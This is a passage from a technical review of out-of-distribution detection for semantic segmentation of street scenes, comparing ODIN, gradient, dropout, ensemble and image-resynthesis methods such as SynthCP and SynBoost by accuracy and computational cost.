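The main tests of ODIN used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, a DenseNet classifier wrongly accepted 34.7% of crops from an unrelated collection using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and 4.3% using ODIN. With a Wide ResNet, ODIN reduced the rate from 38.9% to 23.4%.

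ODIN helped much less when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. A DenseNet trained on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 wrongly accepted 84.1% of images from the other 20 with the MSP, and 81.1% with ODIN. Detecting an auto-rickshaw among cars is probably closer to this case than to detecting the crops.

### What a high temperature does

When $T$ is much larger than the logits, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$. Putting this into the softmax formula gives

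$$S_c(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_c - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the mean of the $K$ logits. Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, derive the same formula. Every score ends up close to $1/K$, but the small differences that remain depend on how far the winning logit is above the mean.

This can reverse the order of two inputs:

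| Quantity | Logits (8, 7, 0) | Logits (4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP ($T=1$) | 0.731 | 0.965 |
| Mean logit | 5 | 1.33 |
| Winning logit minus mean | 3 | 2.67 |
| Softmax score at $T=1000$ | 0.33433 | 0.33422 |

Under the MSP, the first input scores as more anomalous because two of its classes nearly tie. At $T=1000$ the second input scores as more anomalous, and the order has already switched by $T\approx12$.

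The reversal is useful if familiar inputs look like the first column, as in an example from Liang and colleagues. Their network gave a photograph of a dog a high logit for dog, a nearly equal one for cat and much lower ones for car and truck. An unfamiliar image got one high logit, with the others close together. The ordinary softmax lowers the dog photograph's score because its cat logit is close to its dog logit, and a high temperature removes most of that penalty. They found little further gain above $T=100$. This fits the formula, because a higher temperature then shrinks all the differences without changing their order.

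The maximum logit does nearly the same thing without a temperature. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax, so the training loss has no influence on the mean logit. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then pulls the mean towards zero. Begon and Geurts found that the average weights and constants of the last layer were tiny in their image classifiers. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs of the score at $T=1000$ and the maximum logit without its constant term differed by at most 0.2 points on all six test sets.

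The argument should also apply to segmentation networks trained with softmax and weight decay, though Begon and Geurts tested only image classifiers. It holds only if the temperature is large compared with the logits, which it wouldn't be in the networks of Brosch and colleagues, because their training loss produced logits of up to about 1500.

If temperature scaling is nearly the same as the maximum logit, ODIN is worth using only if shifting the image helps. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that temperature scaling generally separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than the shift does. In Begon and Geurts's tests, the shift sometimes made detection worse. With a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, adding the shift to temperature scaling lowered the AUROC from 93.66% to 82.99% on photographs of house numbers but raised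 it from 96.93% to 99.49% on random noise. The shift seemed to help with networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, especially on grey images.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ may explain some of this variation. Liang and colleagues tried 10 temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, and chose the best pair for each OOD dataset using 1,000 images held out from it. A car maker has no such sample of the unfamiliar objects its cars will meet. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little, but Besnier and colleagues warn that tuning on one kind of OOD data doesn't ensure good results on another. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) avoids the problem by choosing $\varepsilon$ without OOD images.

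### One attack per pixel, or one per image

A segmentation network predicts a class for each pixel, so step 2 has no single score to differentiate. Besnier and colleagues argue that ODIN therefore needs one attack per pixel. For a 2048 by 1024 image, this would take 2.1 million backward passes, followed by as many forward passes on the shifted images. At 10 milliseconds each, the backward passes alone would take almost six hours per image.

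Angus and colleagues write the dense version differently. They add up the log-scores of all pixels and differentiate the sum:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \sum_i \log S_{c_i}(x;T)_i\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the winning class at pixel $i$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and software computes it in one backward pass. The procedure then takes two forward passes and one backward pass, or roughly the arithmetic of three forward passes if the software skips the weight gradients.

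The price is that all pixels share one shifted image. A colour value in the image affects the scores of many output pixels, and some of them may need it to go up while others need it to go down. If pixel $i$ had its own attack, its log-score would rise by $\varepsilon \sum_j |g_{ij}|$, where $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of its log-score with respect to colour value $j$. With a shared attack the change is

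$$\varepsilon \sum_j g_{ij} \, \text{sign}\left(\sum_k g_{kj}\right)$$

which is smaller whenever pixel $i$ disagrees with the overall direction, and can even be negative.

Suppose the log-score of a road pixel has a gradient of 3 with respect to one colour value, and the log-score of an obstacle pixel beside it has a gradient of −1. Separate attacks would raise the two log-scores by $3\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. A shared attack uses the sum of the gradients, which is 2, so it increases the colour value. This raises the road pixel's log-score by $3\varepsilon$ and lowers the obstacle's by $\varepsilon$, which makes the obstacle easier to detect than with separate attacks. But if the obstacle's gradient is −5, the sum is −2 and the shared attack decreases the colour value. This raises the obstacle's log-score by $5\varepsilon$ and lowers the road's by $3\varepsilon$, which makes the obstacle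 harder to detect than with separate attacks.

The first case should be more common if known pixels have larger gradients, as Liang and colleagues found for familiar images. Known pixels also usually outnumber the pixels of a small obstacle. But neither Angus and colleagues nor Besnier and colleagues measured how often each case occurs in street scenes.

The formula from Angus and colleagues addresses Besnier and colleagues' objection about computation, but not their objection that changing one pixel can disturb correct predictions over a large area. Besnier and colleagues almost certainly used a shared gradient in their own experiments too. They plot ODIN on a chart of computation whose axis ends at 14 trillion operations per image. Attacking each pixel separately would take 172,800 attacks even for an image of 480 by 360 pixels. That would leave about 80 million operations per attack, far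 too few for a segmentation network.

ODIN's dash for speed in their 2021 table is still fair, since the method takes about three times the arithmetic of the segmentation network alone. Its tick for memory is harder to justify, because the backward pass requires layer outputs to be kept in memory.

### ODIN on street scenes

In *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues adapted ODIN to a network trained on Cityscapes. They perturbed each image to make the winning class more probable at each pixel, then applied temperature scaling. The gain over the MSP was modest enough that they left ODIN out of their tables. They point out that dense ODIN involves interactions between pixels that don't occur when a network classifies a whole image.

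They attribute the weak results of such methods on street scenes partly to false alarms at class edges and in dark or distant areas, which Angus and colleagues also saw. They also attribute them to ambiguous labels, such as those for fences and walls.

Angus and colleagues report that ODIN performed well on all their datasets with both of their networks. However, they left out the input shift because tuning $\varepsilon$ requires OOD data, so they tested only temperature scaling, which at high temperatures ranks pixels much as the maximum logit does. They still tuned the temperature on OOD images, using a quarter of a large collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, and they acknowledge that this gave ODIN an advantage over the other methods.

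Besnier and colleagues kept both parts. The table shows their AUROCs, in percent:

| Score | CamVid-OOD | StreetHazards | BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.2 | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.9 |
| ODIN | 85.3 | 82.3 | 81.7 |

ODIN gains about two points over the MSP, but it does worse than temperature scaling alone on BDD-Anomaly. Its gains over temperature scaling elsewhere may not come from shifting the input. Besnier and colleagues chose the middle row's temperature so that the probabilities would match the network's actual accuracy, but they tuned both of ODIN's settings for the best performance on the validation set.

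### Gradient scores without a full backward pass

A gradient can also be the anomaly score itself. *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Maag and Riedlinger, 2023) computes the gradient of the training loss at each pixel with respect to the last layer's weights. Training brings the loss close to a minimum, so a familiar pixel should produce a small gradient. A large gradient means that training on the pixel would change the weights a lot, which suggests the pixel is unfamiliar.

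The loss requires the true label $y$, which is not available at test time, so Maag and Riedlinger substitute either the predicted class or a uniform label that gives each of the $K$ classes weight $1/K$.

If $\psi_e$ are a pixel's features and $W_{ke}$ the class weights that turn them into logits, the standard gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ke}} = (p_k - y_k)\,\psi_e$$

Each entry is a class factor times a feature factor, so the size of the whole gradient is also a product:

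$$\|\nabla_W L\|_q = \|p - y\|_q \, \|\psi\|_q, \qquad \|v\|_q = \left(\sum_i |v_i|^q\right)^{1/q}$$

Both factors come from the forward pass, so computing two million gradient sizes takes a few multiplications per pixel. Maag and Riedlinger measured an overhead of about 1%.

Their paper, however, prints the class factor as $p_k(1-y_k)$ instead of Begon and Geurts's $p_k - y_k$. With the predicted class as the label, the difference matters little because both versions approach zero as the network becomes certain. With the uniform label, they behave very differently because the standard gradient, $p_k - y_k$, is zero when all classes are equally probable. A score based on that gradient would rate the least certain pixels as the least anomalous.

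The printed factor is proportional to $p_k$. Maag and Riedlinger use $q=0.5$ in their benchmark results, which makes its size proportional to $(\sum_k \sqrt{p_k})^2$. This squared sum is 1 when one class has all the probability, 2 when two classes share it equally, and 19 when 19 classes do. Like entropy, it rises as the probability spreads out.

If their code follows the printed formula, the score is an entropy-like measure multiplied by the size of the feature vector. Their results support this reading, since smaller values of $q$ mostly gave better estimates of where the network was wrong when they used the uniform label. Under the printed formula, the class factor is constant at $q=1$ and moves in the wrong direction when $q$ is larger.

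The score can be useful even if it is not a true gradient. The softmax probabilities lack the length of the feature vector, which tended to be greater for unknown obstacles in one of Zöngür's tests. Maag and Riedlinger also found that adding gradient features to a set of softmax-based features improved estimates of how well each predicted segment overlaps with the true one.

The next table gives their benchmark comparison, with AP in percent. The gradient and entropy results come from their own networks, and the other results come from earlier submissions to the benchmark.

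| Score | LostAndFound-NoKnown | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 30.1 | 5.6 | 15.7 | 28.0 |
| Entropy | 52.0 | 14.0 | 20.6 | 31.6 |
| ODIN | 52.9 | 15.5 | 22.1 | 33.1 |
| Gradient size, uniform label | 69.3 | 26.9 | 16.5 | 42.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.8 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 28.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 17.7 |

ODIN leads the MSP by 5 to 23 points but entropy by no more than 1.5, and entropy needs only one pass. A gap that small could come from the difference in networks. The gradient score leads on three of the four test sets but falls behind entropy on RoadObstacle21. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, its FPR95 was 9.8%, compared with 30.0% for entropy. Maag and Riedlinger did not compare it with the maximum logit or the energy score, which need about as little computation.

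Gradients can also be used with networks that do not predict classes. Maag and Riedlinger cite work by Hornauer and Belagiannis on depth estimation, where gradient size correlated with the accuracy of the predicted distances.

### Dropout sampling and mutual information

Dropout normally disables random neurons during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time, disabling a different random set in each pass. $N$ passes therefore give $N$ sets of class probabilities $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(N)}$ for each pixel, whose average is $\bar{p}$.

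One possible score is the entropy of $\bar{p}$, and another is the variance of the probabilities across passes, summed over the classes. A third is the mutual information, which subtracts the average entropy of the separate passes:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p^{(n)})$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The result is high when the passes are confident but disagree with each other. Two passes over two classes are enough to show the difference:

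| First pass | Second pass | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first row could be a pixel on the edge between road and pavement, where every pass gives the two classes similar probabilities. Entropy flags this pixel but mutual information doesn't, so using mutual information in principle avoids false alarms at edges. The last row could be an unknown object that every pass labels as road with high confidence, which both scores miss.

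Mutual information has given inconsistent results. Among the methods Angus and colleagues tried for separating auto-rickshaws from cars, it was the best on DeepLabv3+ but one of the worst on PSPNet, another convolutional network. The summed variance ranked last or nearly last on real images with both networks, although with PSPNet it was among the best at detecting pure random noise. Bevandić and colleagues also got poor results from mutual information. They suspect that dropout samples too crudely from the networks that the training data would allow, but say more work is needed to be sure.

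Besnier and colleagues got better results with the entropy of the average prediction. With 50 passes, its AUROC was 90.1% on CamVid-OOD, 92.2% on StreetHazards and 82.6% on BDD-Anomaly, second only to their own method on all three datasets. Mutual information may miss a useful signal, since an unknown object can make every pass uncertain in the same way.

This might also explain the very low dropout and ensemble scores in the benchmark table, since those entries may use mutual information. Maag and Riedlinger used it for both methods when they tested how well uncertainty predicts errors on Cityscapes, and both did far worse than the MSP there too.

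Computing mutual information from running totals instead of stored outputs takes 20 numbers per pixel for the 19 Cityscapes classes, or 168 MB at 2048 by 1024 pixels. Computing the summed variance this way takes two totals per class at each pixel, or 319 MB.

Sampling with dropout can take less time than running the whole network once per sample, because the layers before the first dropout layer give the same output every time and need to run only once. Maag and Riedlinger's 25 samples took only 2.1 to 2.5 times as long as a single pass, so most of their network probably ran only once.

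A network without dropout layers must have them added and then be retrained. When Angus and colleagues did this, mean intersection over union on Cityscapes fell from 67.2% to 65.9% for PSPNet and from 79.3% to 72.5% for DeepLabv3+. The 2021 table's warning about segmentation accuracy is therefore justified, though the loss depends on the network.

### Noisy weights and altered images

Adding random noise to the weights of a trained network avoids retraining. Each noisy copy gives slightly different probabilities, which the detector averages and scores in the same way as with dropout. The program can generate each copy when needed instead of storing them all. But if the noise affects every layer, each copy requires a full forward pass.

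Besnier and colleagues tested this with normally distributed noise. The AUROC was 86.4% on CamVid-OOD, 90.7% on StreetHazards and 82.5% on BDD-Anomaly. On StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly, the scores were slightly better than those of their ensemble of three separately trained networks, which took three times as much training.

Test-time augmentation changes the image without changing the network, for example by flipping the image or altering its colours. The program then averages the outputs for the different versions, after flipping back the output for any flipped image so that the pixels line up. Unlike ODIN, it doesn't use a gradient to choose the changes, so it needs no backward pass.

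With 25 passes per image, Besnier and colleagues got an AUROC of 82.1% on CamVid-OOD, below the 83.2% that the MSP reached in one pass. On the other two datasets, the method beat the MSP by about two points. A network trained on flipped and recoloured images may have learned to ignore such changes, in which case its predictions would vary little even on unknown objects.

These sampling methods also work for depth estimation, unlike the softmax and logit scores. The detector can measure how much the predicted distance at a pixel varies between passes instead of comparing class probabilities.

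### Ensembles and multi-head ensembles

A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks instead of altered copies of one network, and the detector scores the average of their outputs. Bevandić and colleagues argue that ensembles are unsuitable for real-time use because all the networks have to be in graphics memory at once.

An ensemble's extra memory is moderate compared with what high-resolution images already require. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports 40 million weights for one DeepLabV3 network and 198 million for an ensemble of five. At four bytes per weight, the four additional members take up about 630 MB, not much more than the output of a single 64-channel layer at 2048 by 1024 pixels. If the members run one after another, they can reuse the same memory for their layer outputs. Time is the bigger constraint, because five members need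 five complete passes.

A multi-head ensemble saves time and memory by sharing the early layers. The image goes through these layers once, and several output branches, or heads, each produce a segmentation. But sharing layers also makes the heads more alike, which can make detection worse because an ensemble detects unknown objects only if its members disagree about them.

The same paper introduces MOoSe, a multi-head design whose heads give different predictions because they use different amounts of context. DeepLabV3 and similar networks contain a spatial pyramid, a set of parallel modules that cover areas of different sizes around each pixel. The normal output head combines all of them. MOoSe adds a head to each module and trains these heads on ordinary segmentation labels. The rest of the network stays frozen, so the original segmentation doesn't change. At test time the detector averages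 the probabilities or logits of all five heads and computes the MSP, entropy or maximum logit from the average.

For a known object, the surroundings and the object's own appearance usually suggest the same class. A head that relies on the surroundings may classify an oversized telephone on a road as a vehicle, but a head that uses only a small area of the image would not. To test whether the heads differ in this way, cars, people and other foreground objects were replaced with random noise, and the heads that used a wider area were better at recovering the correct class.

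The table compares the designs on StreetHazards, with AP in percent. All four use DeepLabV3, and both kinds of ensemble have five members or heads.

| | Single network | Multi-head ensemble | Deep ensemble | MOoSe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 9.11 | 9.69 | 10.22 | 12.53 |
| Entropy | 11.89 | 12.59 | 13.43 | 15.43 |
| Maximum logit | 13.57 | 13.99 | 14.57 | 15.22 |
| Weights (millions) | 40 | 104 | 198 | 43 |

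The scoring formula matters more here than the number of networks. Replacing the MSP with the maximum logit on one network adds 4.5 points, while using five networks with the MSP adds 1.1. One network with the maximum logit also slightly outperforms five with entropy. Consistent with this, the energy score narrowly beats an ensemble on miniMUAD.

MOoSe outperforms the deep ensemble with all three formulas. With the maximum logit, it also lowers FPR95 from the single network's 23.27% to 17.55%, compared with 21.79% for the deep ensemble. It adds about 7% to DeepLabV3's running time. On PSPNet, whose pyramid produces larger feature maps, it doubles the number of weights and adds about 70% to the running time.

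Context accounts for only part of the gain. When all the pyramid modules had the same field of view, the extra heads still raised AP by 1.5 to 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 for the normal version, so some of the benefit seems to come from averaging several heads.

The heads' predictions also differ on some small known objects, such as a street sign, which causes false alarms. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, MOoSe raised the AP of the maximum logit from 10.25% to 13.64%, but FPR95 was still 32.32%. In one of the paper's examples from that dataset, MOoSe marks only the outline of an obstacle on the road and produces more false positives than the original network.

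## Reconstructing the image and comparing

The detectors described so far depend on how the segmentation network responds to an image, so they have little to work with when the network confidently labels a dog as road. Reconstruction methods go back to the image itself. They build a second version of it that should contain only known things, then look for differences. If $x$ is the image, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $d$ a measure of difference, the anomaly score of pixel $i$ is

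$$A_i = d(x, \hat{x})_i$$

For this to work, the reconstruction has to be wrong for unknown objects and roughly right for known ones. The measure $d$ also has to be insensitive to the small errors in the known ones.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called the bottleneck, and expands the list back into an image. Training on ordinary images makes the output as close to the input as possible. At test time, the anomaly score at each pixel is the error between input and output, such as the difference in colour. The method needs no labels or segmentation network.

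Reconstruction-based detection assumes that an autoencoder can only reconstruct images like those it was trained on. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) shows that this assumption can fail even for handwritten digits. In its experiments, each autoencoder was trained on one digit, and the other nine counted as unknown. An autoencoder trained on the digit 1 detected the others almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every bottleneck size. One trained on the digit 8 reached only 0.778, probably because a network that can reconstruct an 8 can also reconstruct most of the curves in a 3 or a 6.

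A wider bottleneck often makes detection worse, because a network with enough room can learn to copy any input. For the digit 2, the AUROC fell from 0.900 with a bottleneck of 4 numbers to 0.652 with 798, about as many as the image has pixels.

Street scenes need a wide bottleneck because they contain so much detail. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) observed in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* that autoencoders tend to produce a lower-quality copy of the whole image, including any unknown object. The loss of quality mostly affects fine texture. If the pixels of a tree alternate between brightness values of 60 and 140, and the autoencoder blurs them all to 100, every pixel has an error of 40. A plain cardboard box with a brightness of 120 might come out at 115, an error of only 5, so the tree looks far more anomalous.

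In *Synthesize then Compare*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured an AUROC of 66.1% and an FPR95 of 91.7% for an autoencoder on StreetHazards. Besnier and colleagues found a similar AUROC of 67.3%.

Autoencoders do better when there is less variety to reproduce. Lis and colleagues reimplemented an earlier detector that trains a small autoencoder, with a hidden layer of 20 numbers, on 8-by-8-pixel patches of empty road. The detector improved considerably when they scored only the road, but it did badly on photographs whose road surfaces looked different from those in Cityscapes.

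Xia and colleagues saw a similar contrast with a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that learns a probability distribution over the compressed numbers. Theirs reconstructs the shapes in a segmentation instead of the image, and they used the quality of the reconstruction to predict the segmentation's accuracy. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.63 for pancreatic tumours, but 0.22 for one of the segmentation networks they tested on Cityscapes. They attribute the lower correlation to small objects disappearing in the reconstruction.

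### Redrawing the scene from its labels

Lis and colleagues avoid copying by redrawing the street scene from a label map alone. A segmentation network assigns every pixel a known class, and a second network, the generator, draws the scene from those labels. The generator therefore has no information about the colour or texture of an unknown object. If the segmentation network labels a box as road, the generator draws road where the box was.

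A confident wrong label makes the MSP fail, but it helps reconstruction methods, because the more of the box is labelled as road, the more clearly the redrawn image differs from the original.

The generator is half of a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). The other half, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph matching a given label map. Xia and colleagues use the standard training objective for such a pair:

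$$\min_G \max_D \; \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x \mid y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(\hat{x} \mid y)\big)\big] \Big), \qquad \hat{x} = G(y)$$

Here $y$ is a label map, $x$ is the matching photograph, $G$ is the generator, $\hat{x}$ is the image it generates, $D$ is the discriminator, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training data. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to make them harder to tell apart. After training, only the generator is needed.

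The label map also leaves out the colour and texture of known objects. A red car may be white in the reconstruction, and subtracting one image from the other would then mark the whole car as anomalous. Lis and colleagues say simple differencing gives no meaningful result, and Xia and colleagues reject it for the same reason.

Lis and colleagues also used redrawing to detect adversarial attacks, which alter an image so that the segmentation fails completely. The redrawn scene then looks nothing like the photograph, so a basic classifier that compares edge patterns in the two images is enough. An unknown object on an otherwise well-labelled street is harder to detect, because the detector has to separate one important difference from many unimportant ones.

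### Training the comparison

Lis and colleagues train a third network, the discrepancy network, to make that separation. It extracts features from both images with VGG, an image classification network, and from the label map with a smaller network. It then combines these features with a measure of how well the two images match at each position and produces a map of the differences that matter.

Such a network needs training examples in which objects have the wrong label. Lis and colleagues make them from ordinary street images:

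1. Take an image with its human-made label map and replace the labels of some randomly chosen objects with other known classes, such as changing a car to vegetation.
2. Have the generator draw a scene from the altered map, so that a bush appears in place of the car.
3. Train the discrepancy network to mark the altered objects by comparing the drawing with the original photograph.

This requires no unknown objects but does require labels that separate one object from the next. Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, could not train their related method on StreetHazards because the dataset has no such labels.

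Lis and colleagues report that their method outperformed dropout sampling and an ensemble of four networks, both scored by output variance. Di Biase and colleagues quote its AUROC as 0.82 on LostAndFound, 0.93 on LostAndFound's road area alone, and 0.83 on Road Anomaly, which Lis and colleagues collected. Di Biase's group raised these scores to 0.93, 0.99 and 0.86 by rebuilding the method with better segmentation and generator networks.

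The method performs worse than this on rare objects. On the hidden test images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the rebuilt version had an AP of only 5.70% and an FPR95 of 48.05%. Softmax entropy had a lower AP, 2.93%, but also a slightly lower FPR95, 44.83%.

It is also unclear how much the redrawn image contributes. Lis and colleagues tried a version of the discrepancy network that used only the photograph and the predicted labels, and it was less accurate but still competitive. A network can apparently find many mistakes just by checking whether a label suits the part of the image it covers.

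Xia and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary segmentation errors in Cityscapes. With errors as the positive class, adding the redrawn image raised AP from 52.17% to 55.53% for the segmentation network FCN-8 and from 48.76% to 49.99% for DeepLab-v2. The redrawn image helps, but the improvement is small given that it requires a generator.

### SynthCP

Xia and colleagues' SynthCP uses one comparison to find segmentation errors and another to find unknown objects. For errors, it trains a comparison network on the segmentation network's real mistakes. A network makes few mistakes on its own training images, so Xia and colleagues divide those images into four parts, train the segmentation network on three and collect its mistakes on the fourth, repeating this until each part has been held out once.

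For unknown objects, SynthCP has no trained comparison network. It runs the segmentation network a second time, on the redrawn image, and compares the internal features from the two runs:

$$A_i = 1 - \frac{f_i(x) \cdot f_i(\hat{x})}{\|f_i(x)\| \, \|f_i(\hat{x})\|}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature vector at pixel $i$ in the last layer. The score is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A car's features should depend less on its colour than its pixels do, so a car that changes from red to white should get a fairly low score.

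The generator also makes mistakes on known objects, which cause false alarms. Xia and colleagues therefore add a filter based on the MSP. Where the winning class has a probability $p$ above 0.999, they replace the score with $1-p$, which is almost zero. The table gives their results on StreetHazards, in percent.

| Score | AP | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 2.2 | 66.1 | 91.7 |
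| MSP | 6.6 | 87.7 | 33.7 |
| SynthCP without the filter | 8.1 | 81.9 | 46.0 |
| SynthCP with the filter | 9.3 | 88.5 | 28.4 |

Without the filter, SynthCP has a better AP than the MSP but a worse AUROC and FPR95. The filter corrects this, but it can also make SynthCP miss objects that the network confidently mislabels, which redrawing is meant to detect. If the network labels a box as road with a probability of 0.9995, the box gets an anomaly score of 0.0005 however different the redrawn image looks.

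SynthCP raises AP to 1.4 times that of the MSP. In the MOoSe paper's comparison on StreetHazards, the maximum logit raised AP to 1.5 times that of the MSP, without a generator or a second pass. The two experiments used different segmentation networks, so the comparison is rough, but it makes SynthCP's extra computation hard to justify on this dataset.

SynthCP's advantage over the MSP at detecting errors also shrinks on unfamiliar streets. *FSNet* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) compared methods trained on Cityscapes by testing them on two other driving datasets, BDD100K and Mapillary. Across two segmentation networks, SynthCP's AP for errors ranged from 1.1 points below the MSP's to 2.4 points above it, compared with 1.5 and 5.2 points above on Cityscapes. This may be because a generator trained on Cityscapes draws streets that look like Cityscapes, so more of the generated image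 differs from the photograph when the photograph was taken elsewhere.

### SynBoost

Di Biase and colleagues distinguish three ways a segmentation network can mislabel an unknown object. It may give the whole object one wrong class, such as labelling a bird as a person. It may break the object into fragments, such as labelling a dog as a mixture of person, vegetation and terrain. Or it may merge the object with the background, such as labelling boxes on a street as road.

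Redrawing works well for objects that the network gives a single wrong class or labels as part of the background. It works badly when an object's labels are fragmented, because the generator can't draw anything sensible from a noisy patch of labels, which makes the comparison harder. But the network is usually uncertain about such patches, so softmax scores can detect them. SynBoost, by Di Biase and colleagues, combines the image comparison with these uncertainty scores.

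It gives the comparison network three extra maps. One is the softmax entropy. Another is based on the gap between the two most probable classes, $D = 1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}$, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are their probabilities. $D$ is 1 if the two classes tie and close to 0 if one class has nearly all the probability. The third map is the perceptual difference between the original pixel and the redrawn one:

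$$V = \sum_{l} \frac{\|a_l - b_l\|_1}{m_l}$$

Layer $l$ of a VGG network outputs $a_l$ for the original image and $b_l$ for the redrawn version, each with $m_l$ values. The formula adds up the absolute differences in each layer, divides by $m_l$ and sums over the layers. This comparison responds more to content and shape than to colour. SynBoost's final score is a weighted average of the comparison network's output and the three maps.

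Di Biase and colleagues also changed the training data. Swapping labels imitates only objects that get a single wrong class, and it trains the comparison network on human-made label maps, although the network receives predicted ones in use. They therefore added the "void" regions of Cityscapes, which contain objects outside the 19 classes, and trained the network to mark them as anomalies using predicted labels. They acknowledge that the method now uses OOD data.

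The next table shows how each change affected the results, in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Version | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, FPR95 | Fishyscapes Static, AP | Fishyscapes Static, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt method of Lis and colleagues | 6 | 48 | 8 | 63 |
| SynBoost's comparison network, swapped labels only | 15 | 63 | 14 | 57 |
| With void regions added | 39 | 64 | 38 | 51 |
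| With the three maps as input | 58 | 66 | 57 | 41 |
| With the weighted average | 55 | 40 | 62 | 26 |

Most of the gain in AP comes from the void regions and the extra maps. The weighted average mainly reduces false alarms, which Di Biase and colleagues attribute to the comparison network's overconfidence. The table has no version without the redrawn image, so it doesn't show whether the generator is still needed once the network has uncertainty maps and examples of unknown objects.

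Without changing the segmentation network, SynBoost reached an AP of 43.22% and an FPR95 of 15.79% on the hidden Fishyscapes Lost & Found test images, and 72.59% and 18.75% on the hidden Static images. Its remaining failures include objects that blend into the background, scenes that don't look like a city, and objects only a few pixels across. Low resolution may contribute to the last problem, because the comparison runs on images reduced to a quarter of their width and height, which shrinks an obstacle 20 pixels wide to 5 pixels.

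### Erasing the road and diffusion

Another way to prevent copying is to erase part of the road and have a network fill the hole from its surroundings (inpainting). The network doesn't receive the erased pixels, so it should fill the hole with road even if an obstacle was there. *A Metacognitive Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection for Segmentation* (Gummadi, Kent and colleagues, 2023) lists two road-specific methods of this general type, one that erases obstacles and one that reconstructs part of the image.

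Inpainting keeps the colour of the surrounding road, which a label map would lose. But if an obstacle extends beyond the hole, the network may continue it into the hole instead of removing it. The method also needs many holes to cover the road, for example 27 for an area of 1,000 by 400 pixels if the holes are 200 pixels wide and high and placed every 100 pixels. A program can process them as a batch, but the amount of computation still grows with the number of holes.

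Diffusion models can also produce the reconstruction. They add random noise to an image and remove it in a series of steps, using a network trained on ordinary scenes. Light noise may leave the unknown object intact, while heavy noise also destroys details of known objects, so the amount of noise has a similar effect to the width of an autoencoder's bottleneck. Each denoising step normally takes one forward pass, so fifty steps on the full image would take as many passes as the dropout sampling in Besnier and colleagues' experiments, though through a different network.

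### Networks, time and memory

The next table shows how many networks each method needs at test time, including the segmentation network if the method uses it. Some of these networks are much smaller than others.

| Method | Networks in memory | Runs for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | autoencoder | one |
| Lis and colleagues | segmentation, generator, comparison | one of each, with the comparison's VGG part applied to both images |
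| SynthCP, unknown objects | segmentation, generator | two of segmentation, one of the generator |
| SynthCP, segmentation errors | segmentation, generator, comparison | one of each, with the comparison's encoder applied to both images |
| SynBoost | segmentation, generator, VGG, comparison | one of each, with VGG and the comparison's image encoder applied to both images |

These stages also have to run in order, because the generator needs the finished label map and the comparison needs the finished reconstructed image. Extra processors therefore shorten the delay much less than they do for an ensemble, whose members can run at the same time.

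Xia and colleagues give no running time or parameter count for SynthCP. Di Biase and colleagues give no parameter count for SynBoost, but they timed each stage on a GTX 1080 Ti desktop graphics card. They also tested a light version with a faster segmentation network and generator. Times are in milliseconds.

| Stage | Resolution | SynBoost | Light version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 2048 × 1024 | 1,256 | 47 |
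| Generator | 1024 × 512 | 192 | 62 |
| Perceptual difference | 512 × 256 | 13 | 13 |
| Comparison | 512 × 256 | 53 | 53 |
| Total | | 1,514 | 175 |

In the full version of SynBoost, the detector adds 258 milliseconds, or 21% of the segmentation time. In the light version it adds only 128 milliseconds, but that is 2.7 times the segmentation time. The detector's speed relative to the segmentation network therefore depends mostly on how slow that network is.

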